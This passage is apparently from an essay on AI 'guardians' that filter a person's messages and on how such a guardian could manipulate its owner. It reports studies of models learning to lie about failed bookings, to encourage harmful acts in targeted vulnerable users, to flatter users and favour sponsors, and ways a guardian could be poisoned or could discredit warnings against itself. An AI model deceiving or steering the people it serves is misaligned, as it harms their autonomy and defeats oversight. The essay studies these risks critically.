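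Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove that this result holds more generally. In their model, an AI knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and tries to get a person to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, she gets no more right than she would from her prior knowledge alone. If they are related, she may gain something, but the AI's best strategy closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. Someone who would get 70 out of 100 right by herself could reach 85 at most.

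The trick works only if the guardian keeps to its rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide a result once he has it. If the guardian could drop any warning, a careful owner would assume that it dropped them all. She would then learn nothing from silence and would refuse every proposal. A guardian therefore needs a reputation for being at least partly reliable before it can steer someone this alert.

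A trusting owner is much easier to steer. She thinks the guardian withholds nothing, so she takes silence as proof that a proposal is good. If the guardian blocks every warning, she will accept all 100 proposals, including the 70 bad ones. Real people are probably closer to her than to the careful calculator, as the participants who didn't notice their rearranged feeds suggest. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) that many people don't know that search engines personalise their results. Most of those who do know can't find out how the results are personalised, so they can't correct for it.

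People can also infer too little from what a filter leaves out. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare a "sophisticated" reader, who considers why an algorithm selected the facts it shows her, with a "naive" one, who takes those facts at face value and fills the gaps with her best guess. The naive reader would learn nothing from a missing warning. Even if the guardian were completely honest, she would still put the chance of a good proposal at 30 percent and refuse every proposal. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones arbitrarily badly, so a guardian needs information about how its owner interprets a missing warning.

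They also show that withholding information can help. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, a reader who saw up to ten well-chosen facts about each home did better than one who saw all 43, because some facts mislead more than they inform. Unlike the commission-seeking guardian, their algorithm is designed to help the reader succeed.

A guardian that stops every warning from reaching an owner who trusts it is manipulating her on almost any definition, since it exploits her false belief about what it does. The public three-in-seven rule is harder to classify, because it doesn't bypass her reasoning or depend on a mistake in it, and she can dismiss the guardian once she has done the calculation. It is perhaps better called disloyalty. A friend who openly sends her articles about the dangers of smoking, because she has said she wants to quit, is neither manipulative nor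 disloyal.

Some developers already want models to respect this kind of distinction. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a statement of values for training models that lists "undisclosed nudging toward conclusions" as a violation of a person's capacity to form their own beliefs. The three-in-seven rule would pass a disclosure test, so a guardian also needs to pass a loyalty test.

### Four rules for choosing what gets through

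How much a guardian can steer its owner's beliefs depends on the rule it uses to filter messages. It could select them by their source, the technique they use, whether they are true, or their predicted effect on those beliefs. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that roughly correspond to each rule.

A source rule admits or blocks a message according to who sent it. Forethought's version, reliability tracking, would check speakers' records on a topic and flag speakers with bad records. If the woman writes the list of trusted senders herself, the guardian has almost no room to steer her. Had she listed the consumer group, the guardian could not have withheld any of its warnings. But the rule admits a swindler who has taken over her nephew's account, and it blocks honest strangers. Even a list of excellent sources can leave gaps. Nguyen imagines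 a man whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He hears all about opera and contemporary art but doesn't learn that his country is sliding into fascism.

A guardian that filters by technique looks at how a message persuades and ignores what it argues for. Forethought's rhetoric highlighting, for example, would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading. The guardian could cheat by applying the rule unevenly, such as by flagging fearmongering in one party's leaflets but not in the other's. An outsider can test for this with pairs of messages that use the same technique to argue for opposite conclusions. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't cover a chatbot that recites forty true facts in ten minutes to persuade someone.

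A truth rule sounds the safest, and it would have forced the guardian to deliver all 70 warnings, since every one was true. Forethought suggests attaching notes to misleading content when a large proportion of readers find the notes helpful, which leaves some of the judgement to readers. The guardian could still steer people on disputed questions, where its opinion decides what counts as false. The rule also can't deal with prayers, jokes or appeals to loyalty, which are mostly neither true nor false, or with a persuader who uses only selected truths.

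If the guardian filters by predicted effect, it blocks whatever it expects to move its owner's beliefs the wrong way, and somebody has to decide which way is wrong. A forecast could justify blocking almost any message, and outsiders could hardly check it, because nobody can observe what the owner would have believed otherwise. This rule requires the guardian to steer her beliefs, which would be an abuse under the other three. Forethought's recommender systems, which aim for long-term endorsement, are a mild version because the owner supplies the target, though what she reads will influence what she endorses. However, this is the only one of the four rules that could catch a persuader who uses only true statements and fair methods.

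The guardian has the least discretion when it filters by a list of sources that the owner writes herself. It has more under a technique rule that outsiders test, more still under a truth rule, and by far the most under an effect rule. But the rules that restrain the guardian best also give a skilled persuader the most freedom. One compromise is for the guardian to use forecasts of a message's effect only to decide whether the message deserves a closer look or a warning, and to remove messages only under one of the narrower rules.

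### Baselines, consent and inspection

People who favour filtering reply that nobody has ever seen the world unfiltered. Before a social media platform ranks anything for a user, it has typically cut millions of items to about 500 candidates, according to a description that Brown quotes. Nguyen agrees that exclusion isn't bad in itself, because many supposed sources of information are terrible. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a guardian to leave beliefs untouched, since no guardian could. But it doesn't make all filters equally acceptable, and it doesn't justify letting someone who stands to gain from what people see choose the filter.

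Another reply is that the owner asked for the filter. A gambler who tells a friend to hide betting advertisements from him is using the friend to carry out his own decision. But consent covers only what a person understood when she gave it. A woman who signed up for protection from scams hasn't agreed to have her cousin's political posts hidden. The three-in-seven rule also shows that she could understand an arrangement completely, agree to it, and gain nothing from it. Consent that she renews after years under the guardian's influence is even more doubtful.

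The guardian could also keep everything it withholds in a folder, like a spam folder, for her to inspect. This may do little by itself, since Piccardi and colleagues' participants could have scrolled down to the demoted posts and their feelings changed anyway. The folder is more useful for spot checks. If she looks at a random tenth of what the guardian withholds, and it has hidden twenty true warnings, she has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of seeing at least one, and one is enough to make her ask questions. This works only if the guardian puts everything it withholds in the folder.

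Brown wants people to be able to control a filter and learn why it chose what it did, partly because people draw conclusions about themselves from what a system shows them. A recommendation can be valuable when it prompts someone to question who she is and what she wants. But a woman whose feed fills up with advice on divorce may start to wonder about her marriage, when the advice appeared only because she opened one article for a friend. Explaining why she was shown the advice would prevent that mistake.

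### Warnings and echo chambers

The remaining reply is that a guardian can warn about a message instead of removing it. A warning leaves the message where the owner can read it and gives her a reason she can reject. This is usually more respectful than removal, but Nguyen's work on closed communities shows how a warning can be worse.

Nguyen distinguishes *epistemic bubbles* from *echo chambers*, which people often confuse. In a bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps because of an accidental omission. In an echo chamber, they may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen thinks bubbles are fragile, because someone who finally meets the missing argument has no particular reason to dismiss it. Echo chambers are much harder to break. For example, a cult leader can tell his followers that outsiders will call the group a cult. When outsiders do, his followers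 trust him more because he predicted it. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption*.

A filter that removes messages tends to produce a bubble. A guardian that tells a user "people who say this are trying to manipulate you" starts to create an echo chamber, and the effect would be strongest if it also warned her about messages that criticise the guardian. Much depends on whether the warning is about one message or a whole source. "This account logged in from a new phone an hour ago" gives her a fact about one message that she can check, while "Don't trust this newspaper" gives her a reason to discount everything the newspaper publishes, including any correction of the guardian's mistakes.

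Nguyen accepts that distrust can be justified, and gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany, who would have been right to think most people around him corrupt and untrustworthy. The opponent's beliefs would have had much the same structure as those in an echo chamber, but they would have been true. A guardian therefore can't recognise an echo chamber from its structure alone, and also has to judge whether the outsiders deserve the distrust.

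Other philosophers dispute parts of this account. Pollock, in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, takes up the claim that bubbles are easy to burst. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt that claim, since people who switched off the algorithm kept the political views they had formed under it. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* concerns a dispute over whether a bubble can ever be good. On Nguyen's definition it hardly can, because a bubble has inadequate coverage. A narrow filter that still lets in what its owner needs to know would not be a bubble. It is therefore more useful for designers to ask whether a guardian lets enough through than whether it removes things.

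Someone whose information is filtered should also be careful about treating agreement among sources as evidence. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads the same headline in a stack of identical newspapers and grows more confident with each copy. If a guardian admits only sources that share its owner's opinion of a diet, their agreement is almost no evidence about the diet, because it results from the guardian's selection.

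### Withholding for the person's own good

A guardian might withhold a true message because it expects the message to mislead. Philosophers call this *epistemic paternalism*, which means controlling what information people receive, without asking them, for the good of their own beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with an example from the courts. As *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) recounts, Goldman considered the principle that anyone who controls the evidence should share everything relevant that is easy to provide. Judges break this principle when they keep hearsay or a defendant's past crimes from a jury, because they expect jurors to give such evidence too much weight and therefore reach the truth less often. Goldman thought withholding evidence could be justified in cases like this.

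Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in a book-length defence, *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argued that people tend to overrate their own judgement, so those who most need help are unlikely to volunteer for it. He would still allow interference only under strict conditions, including evidence that it is highly likely to leave the people affected better informed. Many guardians would struggle to meet that condition, because manipulative messages are so rare that most of what a guardian blocks may be harmless.

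Courts also have safeguards that a personal guardian lacks. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides argue over what to exclude, and a higher court can review the decision. Jurors know that judges exclude evidence, and the exclusions apply to only one case, whereas a guardian would decide alone what someone sees on every subject for years.

The dispute has spread well beyond the courts. The essays in *Epistemic Paternalism Reconsidered* (2020) ask whether anyone may interfere with people's inquiries without their consent, particularly in medicine and science communication. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) considers the same problem for AI, using the case of a user who sincerely wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. The user may find constant corrections pedantic, but an AI that adds none may be failing in its responsibility to the truth.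 The paper suggests a minimum that no user could switch off, such as a refusal to incite violence, but leaves open how much the AI should push back beyond that.

A personal guardian has little reason to filter messages without asking its owner, because asking is easy. A judge can't ask jurors whether they want to hear about a past conviction without revealing that there is one, but a guardian can ask its owner in advance about whole categories of message, such as anonymous rumours about people she knows. If she chooses not to see the rumours, withholding them is no longer paternalism, and she can change her mind later.

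### Hard cases

Gwern's *Guardian Angels* includes among its epigraphs a passage from *The Return of the King* about Denethor, a ruler who looks into a magical seeing stone. His enemy can't bend his will or make the stone show anything false, but can choose what it shows. In the quoted passage, what Denethor learns is "doubtless, often of service to him", but seeing the enemy's strength drives him to despair. Near the end of the novel, he has seen a real fleet with black sails coming up the river and takes it for the enemy's, not knowing that his allies have captured it.

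A rule that blocked only falsehoods would have let through everything the stone showed Denethor. A guardian that blocked the stone because of its effect on him would have protected his spirits but left him, a commander, unaware of the army marching on his city. He needed one more fact, about who was on board the ships. When a persuader works by selecting truths, supplying the missing facts is usually a better defence than blocking the persuader's message.

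Sometimes devastating news is true and leaves nothing out. If a scan shows that a woman has incurable cancer, no missing fact will make it good news. A rule that judges messages by their effect on her might hide the letter telling her the result, which would take away her chance to put her affairs in order and say goodbye. At most, the guardian should choose when she sees it, so that she doesn't read it alone at three in the morning. Delaying the letter is still a form of control, and the delay should last no longer than she has agreed to in advance.

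A sincere missionary is difficult for other reasons. He wants to change her deepest beliefs and says so. He may talk about hell, which looks like an appeal to fear, but he believes the danger is real and thinks it would be cruel to keep quiet. A source rule that favours familiar senders would protect whatever religion she grew up in. A technique rule that looks for signs of a cult has its own bias. Nguyen notes that some scholars of religion reject the standard account of cult indoctrination, which they see as a way to delegitimise and repress minority faiths. A guardian could fairly tell her that the friendly study group hasn't disclosed which church runs it, or that its leaders tell new members to stop speaking to their families, but she should decide for herself whether to believe in hell.

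Suppose a woman has looked after her disabled brother for twenty years, and a very capable AI sends her an argument that she should leave him and spend her time and money on strangers in greater need. She can't find a mistake in it. The conclusion horrifies her today, but if the argument persuades her, she will approve of the conclusion next year. We can't use her later approval to decide whether the guardian should have let the argument through, because she would also have gone on approving of her present life if the guardian had blocked it.

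Brown's account of authenticity supports both sides. It holds that people should act on the desires they endorse on reflection, which favours her brother, but also that they create and revise such desires over a lifetime. Gwern's principles conflict too. A guardian that hid the argument to preserve her values would be guiding her, which mental sovereignty forbids unless the wish to be guided is her own, and might stop her from developing her ideals. If the guardian let the argument through, whichever AI writes best might choose her values.

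The guardian could instead deliver the argument together with the best case it can make for staying. If a system can argue equally well for either side, she can't judge which side is right by how convincing she finds its argument. Costello and colleagues' experiment, where the truth had no consistent advantage over conspiracy theories, suggests that this is a real possibility. If the opposing case were strong, she would see that the first argument may have been persuasive because of the writer's skill. A weak case would be harder to interpret, because she couldn't easily tell whether the argument was sound or the guardian was just a worse writer than the persuader.

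## How a guardian can come to manipulate the person it protects

A guardian that can answer a persuader's best argument can also make its own arguments and could use them on its owner. This can happen without anyone planning it. The company that runs the guardian may profit from steering the owner, or training may favour flattery because people reward it. A guardian that aims for her later approval may get it by changing her opinions instead of improving her choices. One that learns from her answers may slowly change her while trying to copy her. Someone may also have tampered with the guardian.

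### What the provider earns

Someone has to pay for a guardian, and ChatGPT shows how quickly advertisers can start doing so. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs auctions for the ad space. A guardian could work this out far better because it would also read the user's email.

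OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels the ads, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company tries to keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. A labelled ad isn't manipulative in itself, because the user can see that someone is selling something. A paid recommendation that looks like the guardian's own advice is more dangerous.

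Language models often give such advice when the company deploying them asks for it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator mildly encouraged it. The paper's own test of twelve models closely matched that result. The best defence it found was a short extra request from the user, which cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on ten open models and to zero on two from OpenAI. This helps a person who knows when to make the request, but people would get a guardian so that they didn't have to know. If the operator has encouraged the guardian itself to favour sponsors, its owner may have no reason to suspect anything.

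Charging owners directly removes the advertiser, but the provider would still gain from keeping owners slightly frightened. Gwern would fund guardians through subscriptions, though he objects to chatbots that depend on them. An owner can't observe the attacks that would have happened without her guardian, so she has to rely on its own count of how many it stopped. Its provider would be in the position of a burglar-alarm company that could choose which crime reports its customers read.

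Gwern has a partial answer. He would count every interruption against the guardian, so that a good one bothers its owner less each month. He would also give the founders most of the votes, so that investors could not force the company to chase revenue. That would protect the guardian's owners from the investors but leave them dependent on the founders.

Political pressure is harder to document, because a company that gives in to it has reason to hide it. A government that can shut down a provider might ask it to treat an opposition movement's appeals as manipulation. The provider's guardians would then block the movement's leaflets, and few owners would know that any had been sent. The sealed servers that Gwern favours would not prevent this, because the company still writes the program that runs inside them.

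### Training on approval

Suppose a provider resists all this and trains its guardian only to please the guardian's owner. Companies can already do this cheaply, because users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested where this can lead. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Meta's Llama model and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that had received a thumbs-up and away from those that had received a thumbs-down.

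In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether a trip to New York was wise in such weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, and within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

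Most real people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2 percent of the simulated users did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. When a second model screened out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead. Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not detect the model that had targeted 2 percent of its users.

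These users were simulated, the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the models were small, although the effect also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study in which training on ratings from real people produced similar but milder effects. They expect a model trained separately for each user to be worse, because it could learn one person's weaknesses in detail. A personal guardian that learned from its owner's approval would be trained this way.

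Later research has concentrated on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Given online forum posts about disputes in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

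The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either an agreeable or a critical AI. Those who talked to the agreeable AI came away about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Many described agreeable models as "objective" or "fair".

This matters for a guardian because it often has to deliver unwelcome news. A woman in love with a romance fraudster doesn't want to hear that her fiancé doesn't exist. If her guardian has learned that she gives a thumbs-down when it raises doubts about him, it may tell her instead that trust takes courage. That would be manipulation even if no one intended it, because the guardian would be exploiting her hopes to gain her approval.

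Knowing her well could make this more likely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, sometimes preceded by a one-paragraph profile of the user or a long conversation. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model went along with a claim it should have questioned.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
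|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation, without a profile | −1.45 |

Adding the user's profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding another person's profile made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14 percent of those whose writers seemed open to it. The woman who has made up her mind about her fiancé is therefore likely to get the least resistance. These profiles were in the prompt, though. Training a person's character into the weights, as Gwern proposes,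 might have a different effect.

People's ratings are less clearly to blame. In three large collections of human preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often because the user was right. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, but their participants had a personal stake in the conversations they judged, as a guardian's owner would, while most raters do not.

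An AI judge can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking guides for pleasant-sounding values and used them to train a small model. The guide for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. Guides that stressed such values produced about three points more inappropriate agreement than guides that stressed their opposites. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and a random 20 gave mixed results. Still, a regulator who asked for harmony might get a guardian that avoids correcting people's mistakes.

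Some findings are more reassuring. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, on open-ended questions, personalised models validated users' feelings more but accepted their framing of the problem less. A guardian could be kind to the woman and still question her story about her fiancé. People also notice some flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which a model that was both very friendly and very agreeable lost users' trust because it seemed manipulative. But training on approval would discourage only the flattery the owner notices.

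### Aiming for later endorsement

Forethought wants a guardian to aim for endorsement on reflection, so the woman would rate its advice after she had found out about her fiancé. This delay would discourage flattery that she later regrets. But the guardian can raise the later rating either by improving her choice or by changing her so that she judges the choice more favorably.

Suppose a friend asks her to put her savings into his restaurant, and her guardian can see that the restaurant will fail. The guardian's goal is the highest possible rating from her, out of ten, a year from now. It has two options:

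- It can show her what is wrong with the accounts. She keeps her money, the friendship cools, and a year later she gives the guardian a 7.
- It can say nothing, let her invest, and spend the year choosing articles and conversations that teach her to value loyalty above money. She loses her savings. If the lessons work, she is proud of what she did and gives the guardian a 9. If they don't, she gives it a 2.

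If *p* is the chance that the lessons work, the second option has an average rating of 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p*, which is more than 7 when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. So a guardian with the same goal will show her the accounts if it is bad at changing minds, but let her lose the money if it is good at it. Before she invests, the woman would be appalled by the second plan, but her opinion at that point doesn't count toward the guardian's goal.

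*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. The usual mathematical model of AI training scores every action with a single fixed reward function. This paper's model has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and the AI's actions can change that state. Someone must then decide which state's reward function to use to score the AI's actions.

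In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob scores this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and as a believer he scores each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, *n* showings in a row are worth −100 + 100(*n* − 1). Three showings come to +100, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. If only Bob's final judgement counts, one showing is enough, because he is already a believer when he makes it. Carroll and colleagues say that this second rule gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, and that it resembles the standard way of training chatbots on ratings given after the answer.

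They compare eight rules and find a serious fault in each. Five of them bear most directly on a guardian:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it looks at least three steps ahead |
| The person's at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it looks only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | If Bob is already a believer, the AI keeps him one, even if he begins to change his mind |
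| The person's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help anyone grow beyond where they were heading anyway |
| Every possible version of the person, each of whom must prefer the result to doing nothing | The AI may not be allowed to do anything at all |

Judging by the person's original values can produce misery, even though it looks like the safest choice. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

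Shortening an AI's planning horizon doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate either. Clickbait works at once, so even a system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to use it. A system that plans further ahead can account for some of clickbait's later drawbacks, but it can also benefit from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that longer horizons can make influence worthwhile in a simple class of cases, where the AI can change someone once and irreversibly. If the change permanently raises the average score the AI can earn, making it is the best policy for any AI that plans far enough ahead. This result is relevant to a guardian meant to last a lifetime, because it would plan very far ahead.

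A formula can't just rule out all influence, because some influence is good. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano practice, the numbers could stay the same. A child who hates practising may become an adult who is grateful for it, and many people would think the teacher had done well. We therefore can't distinguish the teacher from the manipulator by the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

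The argument shows only that the incentive exists, but Williams and colleagues' experiments come close to testing it in practice. In one setting, users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, enjoyed it if they went ahead, and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. The researchers admit that the setting is unrealistic, and the model changed what users did rather than what they valued.

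Forethought's safeguards, such as delayed ratings and longer interviews, would help against cruder cheating. But in the restaurant case, all the evidence would come from a woman whose values the guardian had already changed.

### Good intentions and slow drift

A guardian trained to copy its owner has no rating to maximize. It predicts what she would want and tries to do that better than she would. The danger is that it may act on a mistaken idea of what is good for her, then help make that idea true.

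Critics of Gwern's proposal argue that personalisation multiplies the alignment problem, because each owner's model can go wrong in its own way. One critic, who had tried to train models to imitate the critic's own behaviour, found the results extremely biased and saw no way to separate matching a person's wishes from flattering them. A guardian might delete its owner's old project because it predicts she will never finish it, or cut off her internet at eight in the evening because it predicts she would have done so herself. Even if both predictions are right, the guardian has made these decisions for her.

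A guardian that gives kind reasons for its advice may still not be serving its owner. When Williams and colleagues had their trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It also quite often said it was willing to deceive people for their own good. This reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply, but anyone reading it would have seen what looked like concern for the user, even when the model was encouraging something dangerous.

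Gwern's essay already answers worries about drift. A guardian only has to keep the drift slow, and frequent questions should do that: "If you're still unsure---ask more questions." This is a good answer to ordinary misunderstandings, because a guardian that asks before deleting a project will not delete one the person wants to keep.

That answer is weaker if the questions themselves affect her. Suppose a woman is at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how much she values her career over her family, but her guardian puts her at 60 and bases its questions on that estimate. It asks which family commitments she would drop for a promotion, not whether she wants the promotion. Each exchange moves the guardian's estimate towards her actual position, but also moves her slightly towards the estimate. If the estimate always moves nine times as far as she does, they will meet at 51.

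Asking twice as often makes them meet sooner, but they still meet at 51. After that, the guardian predicts her answers perfectly, so a test of its accuracy would detect no problem. If its next mistake leans the other way, she will move back. But if the underlying model always leans towards careers, ten mistakes of ten points each will move her to 60, where the guardian wrongly placed her at the start.

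How far she moves depends on how leading the questions are, and Gwern's method may increase their effect. He would have the guardian ask the questions whose answers it finds hardest to predict, since it learns most from these. She won't have made up her mind about many of them, and that is when the wording is likely to influence her most. Gwern reports that he often needs a break after answering questions chosen by a language model. This suggests that the questions make him think, which he would count as a benefit, and people do change their minds for good reasons when asked something hard.

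The guardian also helps write its own training material. Gwern proposes having the model annotate its owner's old messages with what they mean, then train on the annotations. If the model mistakes the owner's bitter joke about her sister for a confession, it will train on that mistake as evidence about the owner.

Stored memories can do the same. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term *memory-induced sycophancy* for cases where an assistant defers to a user's stored beliefs when the user needs an impartial answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for a similar fault, in which an assistant relies on an old belief or decision from memory instead of current evidence. Suppose a woman told her guardian in March that her sister couldn't be trusted with money. In October the sister offers a fair plan for their mother's care, and the guardian reminds the woman of what she said in March. The woman rejects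 the plan, and the guardian records the rejection as more evidence that she distrusts her sister.

Friends and spouses change each other in much the same way, and few people would call that manipulation. But they can recognise each other's opinions and resist them. An emulator presents its suggestions as what its user would have said herself, so she has less reason to ask where they came from.

### Tampering and hidden loyalty

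The remaining danger is that someone deliberately builds or alters a guardian to serve interests other than its owner's. It might protect its owner from every swindler but one, or give honest advice on everything except a certain company's products or a certain candidate. Its good record on everything else would help hide the manipulation.

One way a guardian can come to manipulate people is through its training data. Companies screen this data for harmful material, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A screen may be good at recognising individual harmful examples and still miss what many innocent-looking examples teach together. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a booking assistant trained on material that a second model had approved likewise learned to steer people.

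A guardian that keeps training on its owner's email would also learn from emails an attacker sends. Gwern cites research in which training a model on made-up documents implanted beliefs in it, as long as the documents were plausible. He hopes to use this technique to help a guardian learn, but an attacker could use it just as well to convince the guardian that a particular broker is honest. Gwern also notes that even well-meant training carries some risk, because examples that only show a model being helpful may produce misalignment.

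Suppose a guardian handles 73,000 messages a year, or 200 a day, and acts disloyally on ten of the 73,000. An owner who carefully reviewed 100 of its decisions, chosen at random, would have about a 1.4 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. General safety tests might do no better, because the guardian would behave normally unless a particular broker or candidate came up.

The resulting behaviour may not show whether anyone intended it. Williams and colleagues compare extreme personalisation to a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a particular signal is present. In their 2 percent experiment, the signal was a vulnerable user, and no attacker had planted the fault. They add that a user could accidentally train a similar fault into her own model by approving of the wrong things. A guardian that always favours one broker may do so because a corrupt maker built it that way, or because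 its owner once praised it for a lucky investment.

### Why a guardian would be good at it

Any persuader might be greedy, flattering, mistaken or corrupt. A guardian would also have advantages that few other persuaders can match.

A guardian would have intimate information about its owner. This may not make its arguments much more convincing, since tailoring added so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It could help more with timing, because a guardian built to detect hurry and distress would detect when its owner is tired or lonely, while a stranger would have to guess.

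The guardian would also have its owner's trust, and wrong advice is more dangerous when people think the adviser is impartial. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable advice had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence. An owner has more reason than most people to think her guardian is objective, because she got it for impartial judgement of other people's messages.

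Most persuaders also have to compete with whatever else a person reads. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded while participants went on hearing other people's opinions. A guardian could repeat its case every day and decide how much of the opposing case the person saw. Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot, which barely changed anyone's politics, did not control what its users saw in the news or heard from friends and by email.

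A guardian could also discredit anyone who tried to warn its owner. Suppose the great-aunt's daughter notices her mother repeating odd opinions and writes to her that the guardian may be behind them. The guardian can label the letter an attempt to isolate her mother from a source of protection, a tactic a real manipulator might well use. If the guardian already raises four false alarms a day by mistake, a deliberate fifth will not stand out.

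## Who guards the guardians

If an AI guardian reads a woman's letters before she does, her daughter can't easily write to warn her about the guardian. Someone else has to check the guardian, and whoever does may need to be checked too.

An AI guardian that can protect a person's beliefs knows enough about changing minds to manipulate that person, so someone needs to check it. That checker could be mistaken, bribed or deceived, and so needs checking too, as does every checker after it. Because the number of checkers is limited, the chain has to end somewhere. It may end at a checker that nobody checks, in which case everyone depends on that checker's honesty. Or it may end with the people the guardian is supposed to protect, but they learn about the world partly through the guardian, so it can influence how they judge its conduct.

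This last difficulty is worse for guardians of beliefs than for most other guards. A guardian that manipulates a person's beliefs can also weaken that person's ability to detect the manipulation, whereas a bank manager can still count the money after a night watchman steals some of it.

### Hurwicz's circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took the title of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards couldn't be trusted either. Hurwicz disagrees with a character in Plato's *Republic* who calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. As evidence, he cites a 1998 newspaper report about court-appointed guardians who dishonestly spent the money of the people in their care.

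Hurwicz suggests that the chain of guards need not be endless if it forms a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If guard 1 also watches guard 3, three guards are enough and none goes unwatched. Hurwicz adds that the watching must make the guards behave honestly.

Three guards watching one another in a circle can keep each other honest only if each can notice another's dishonesty, has the power to stop it, and prefers stopping it to taking a share. If all three are dishonest, none of them would object. Hurwicz observes that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else cheats. He also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs, so the people overseeing the agency profited from the bribery. Senior judicial officials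 eventually broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which also helped their careers.

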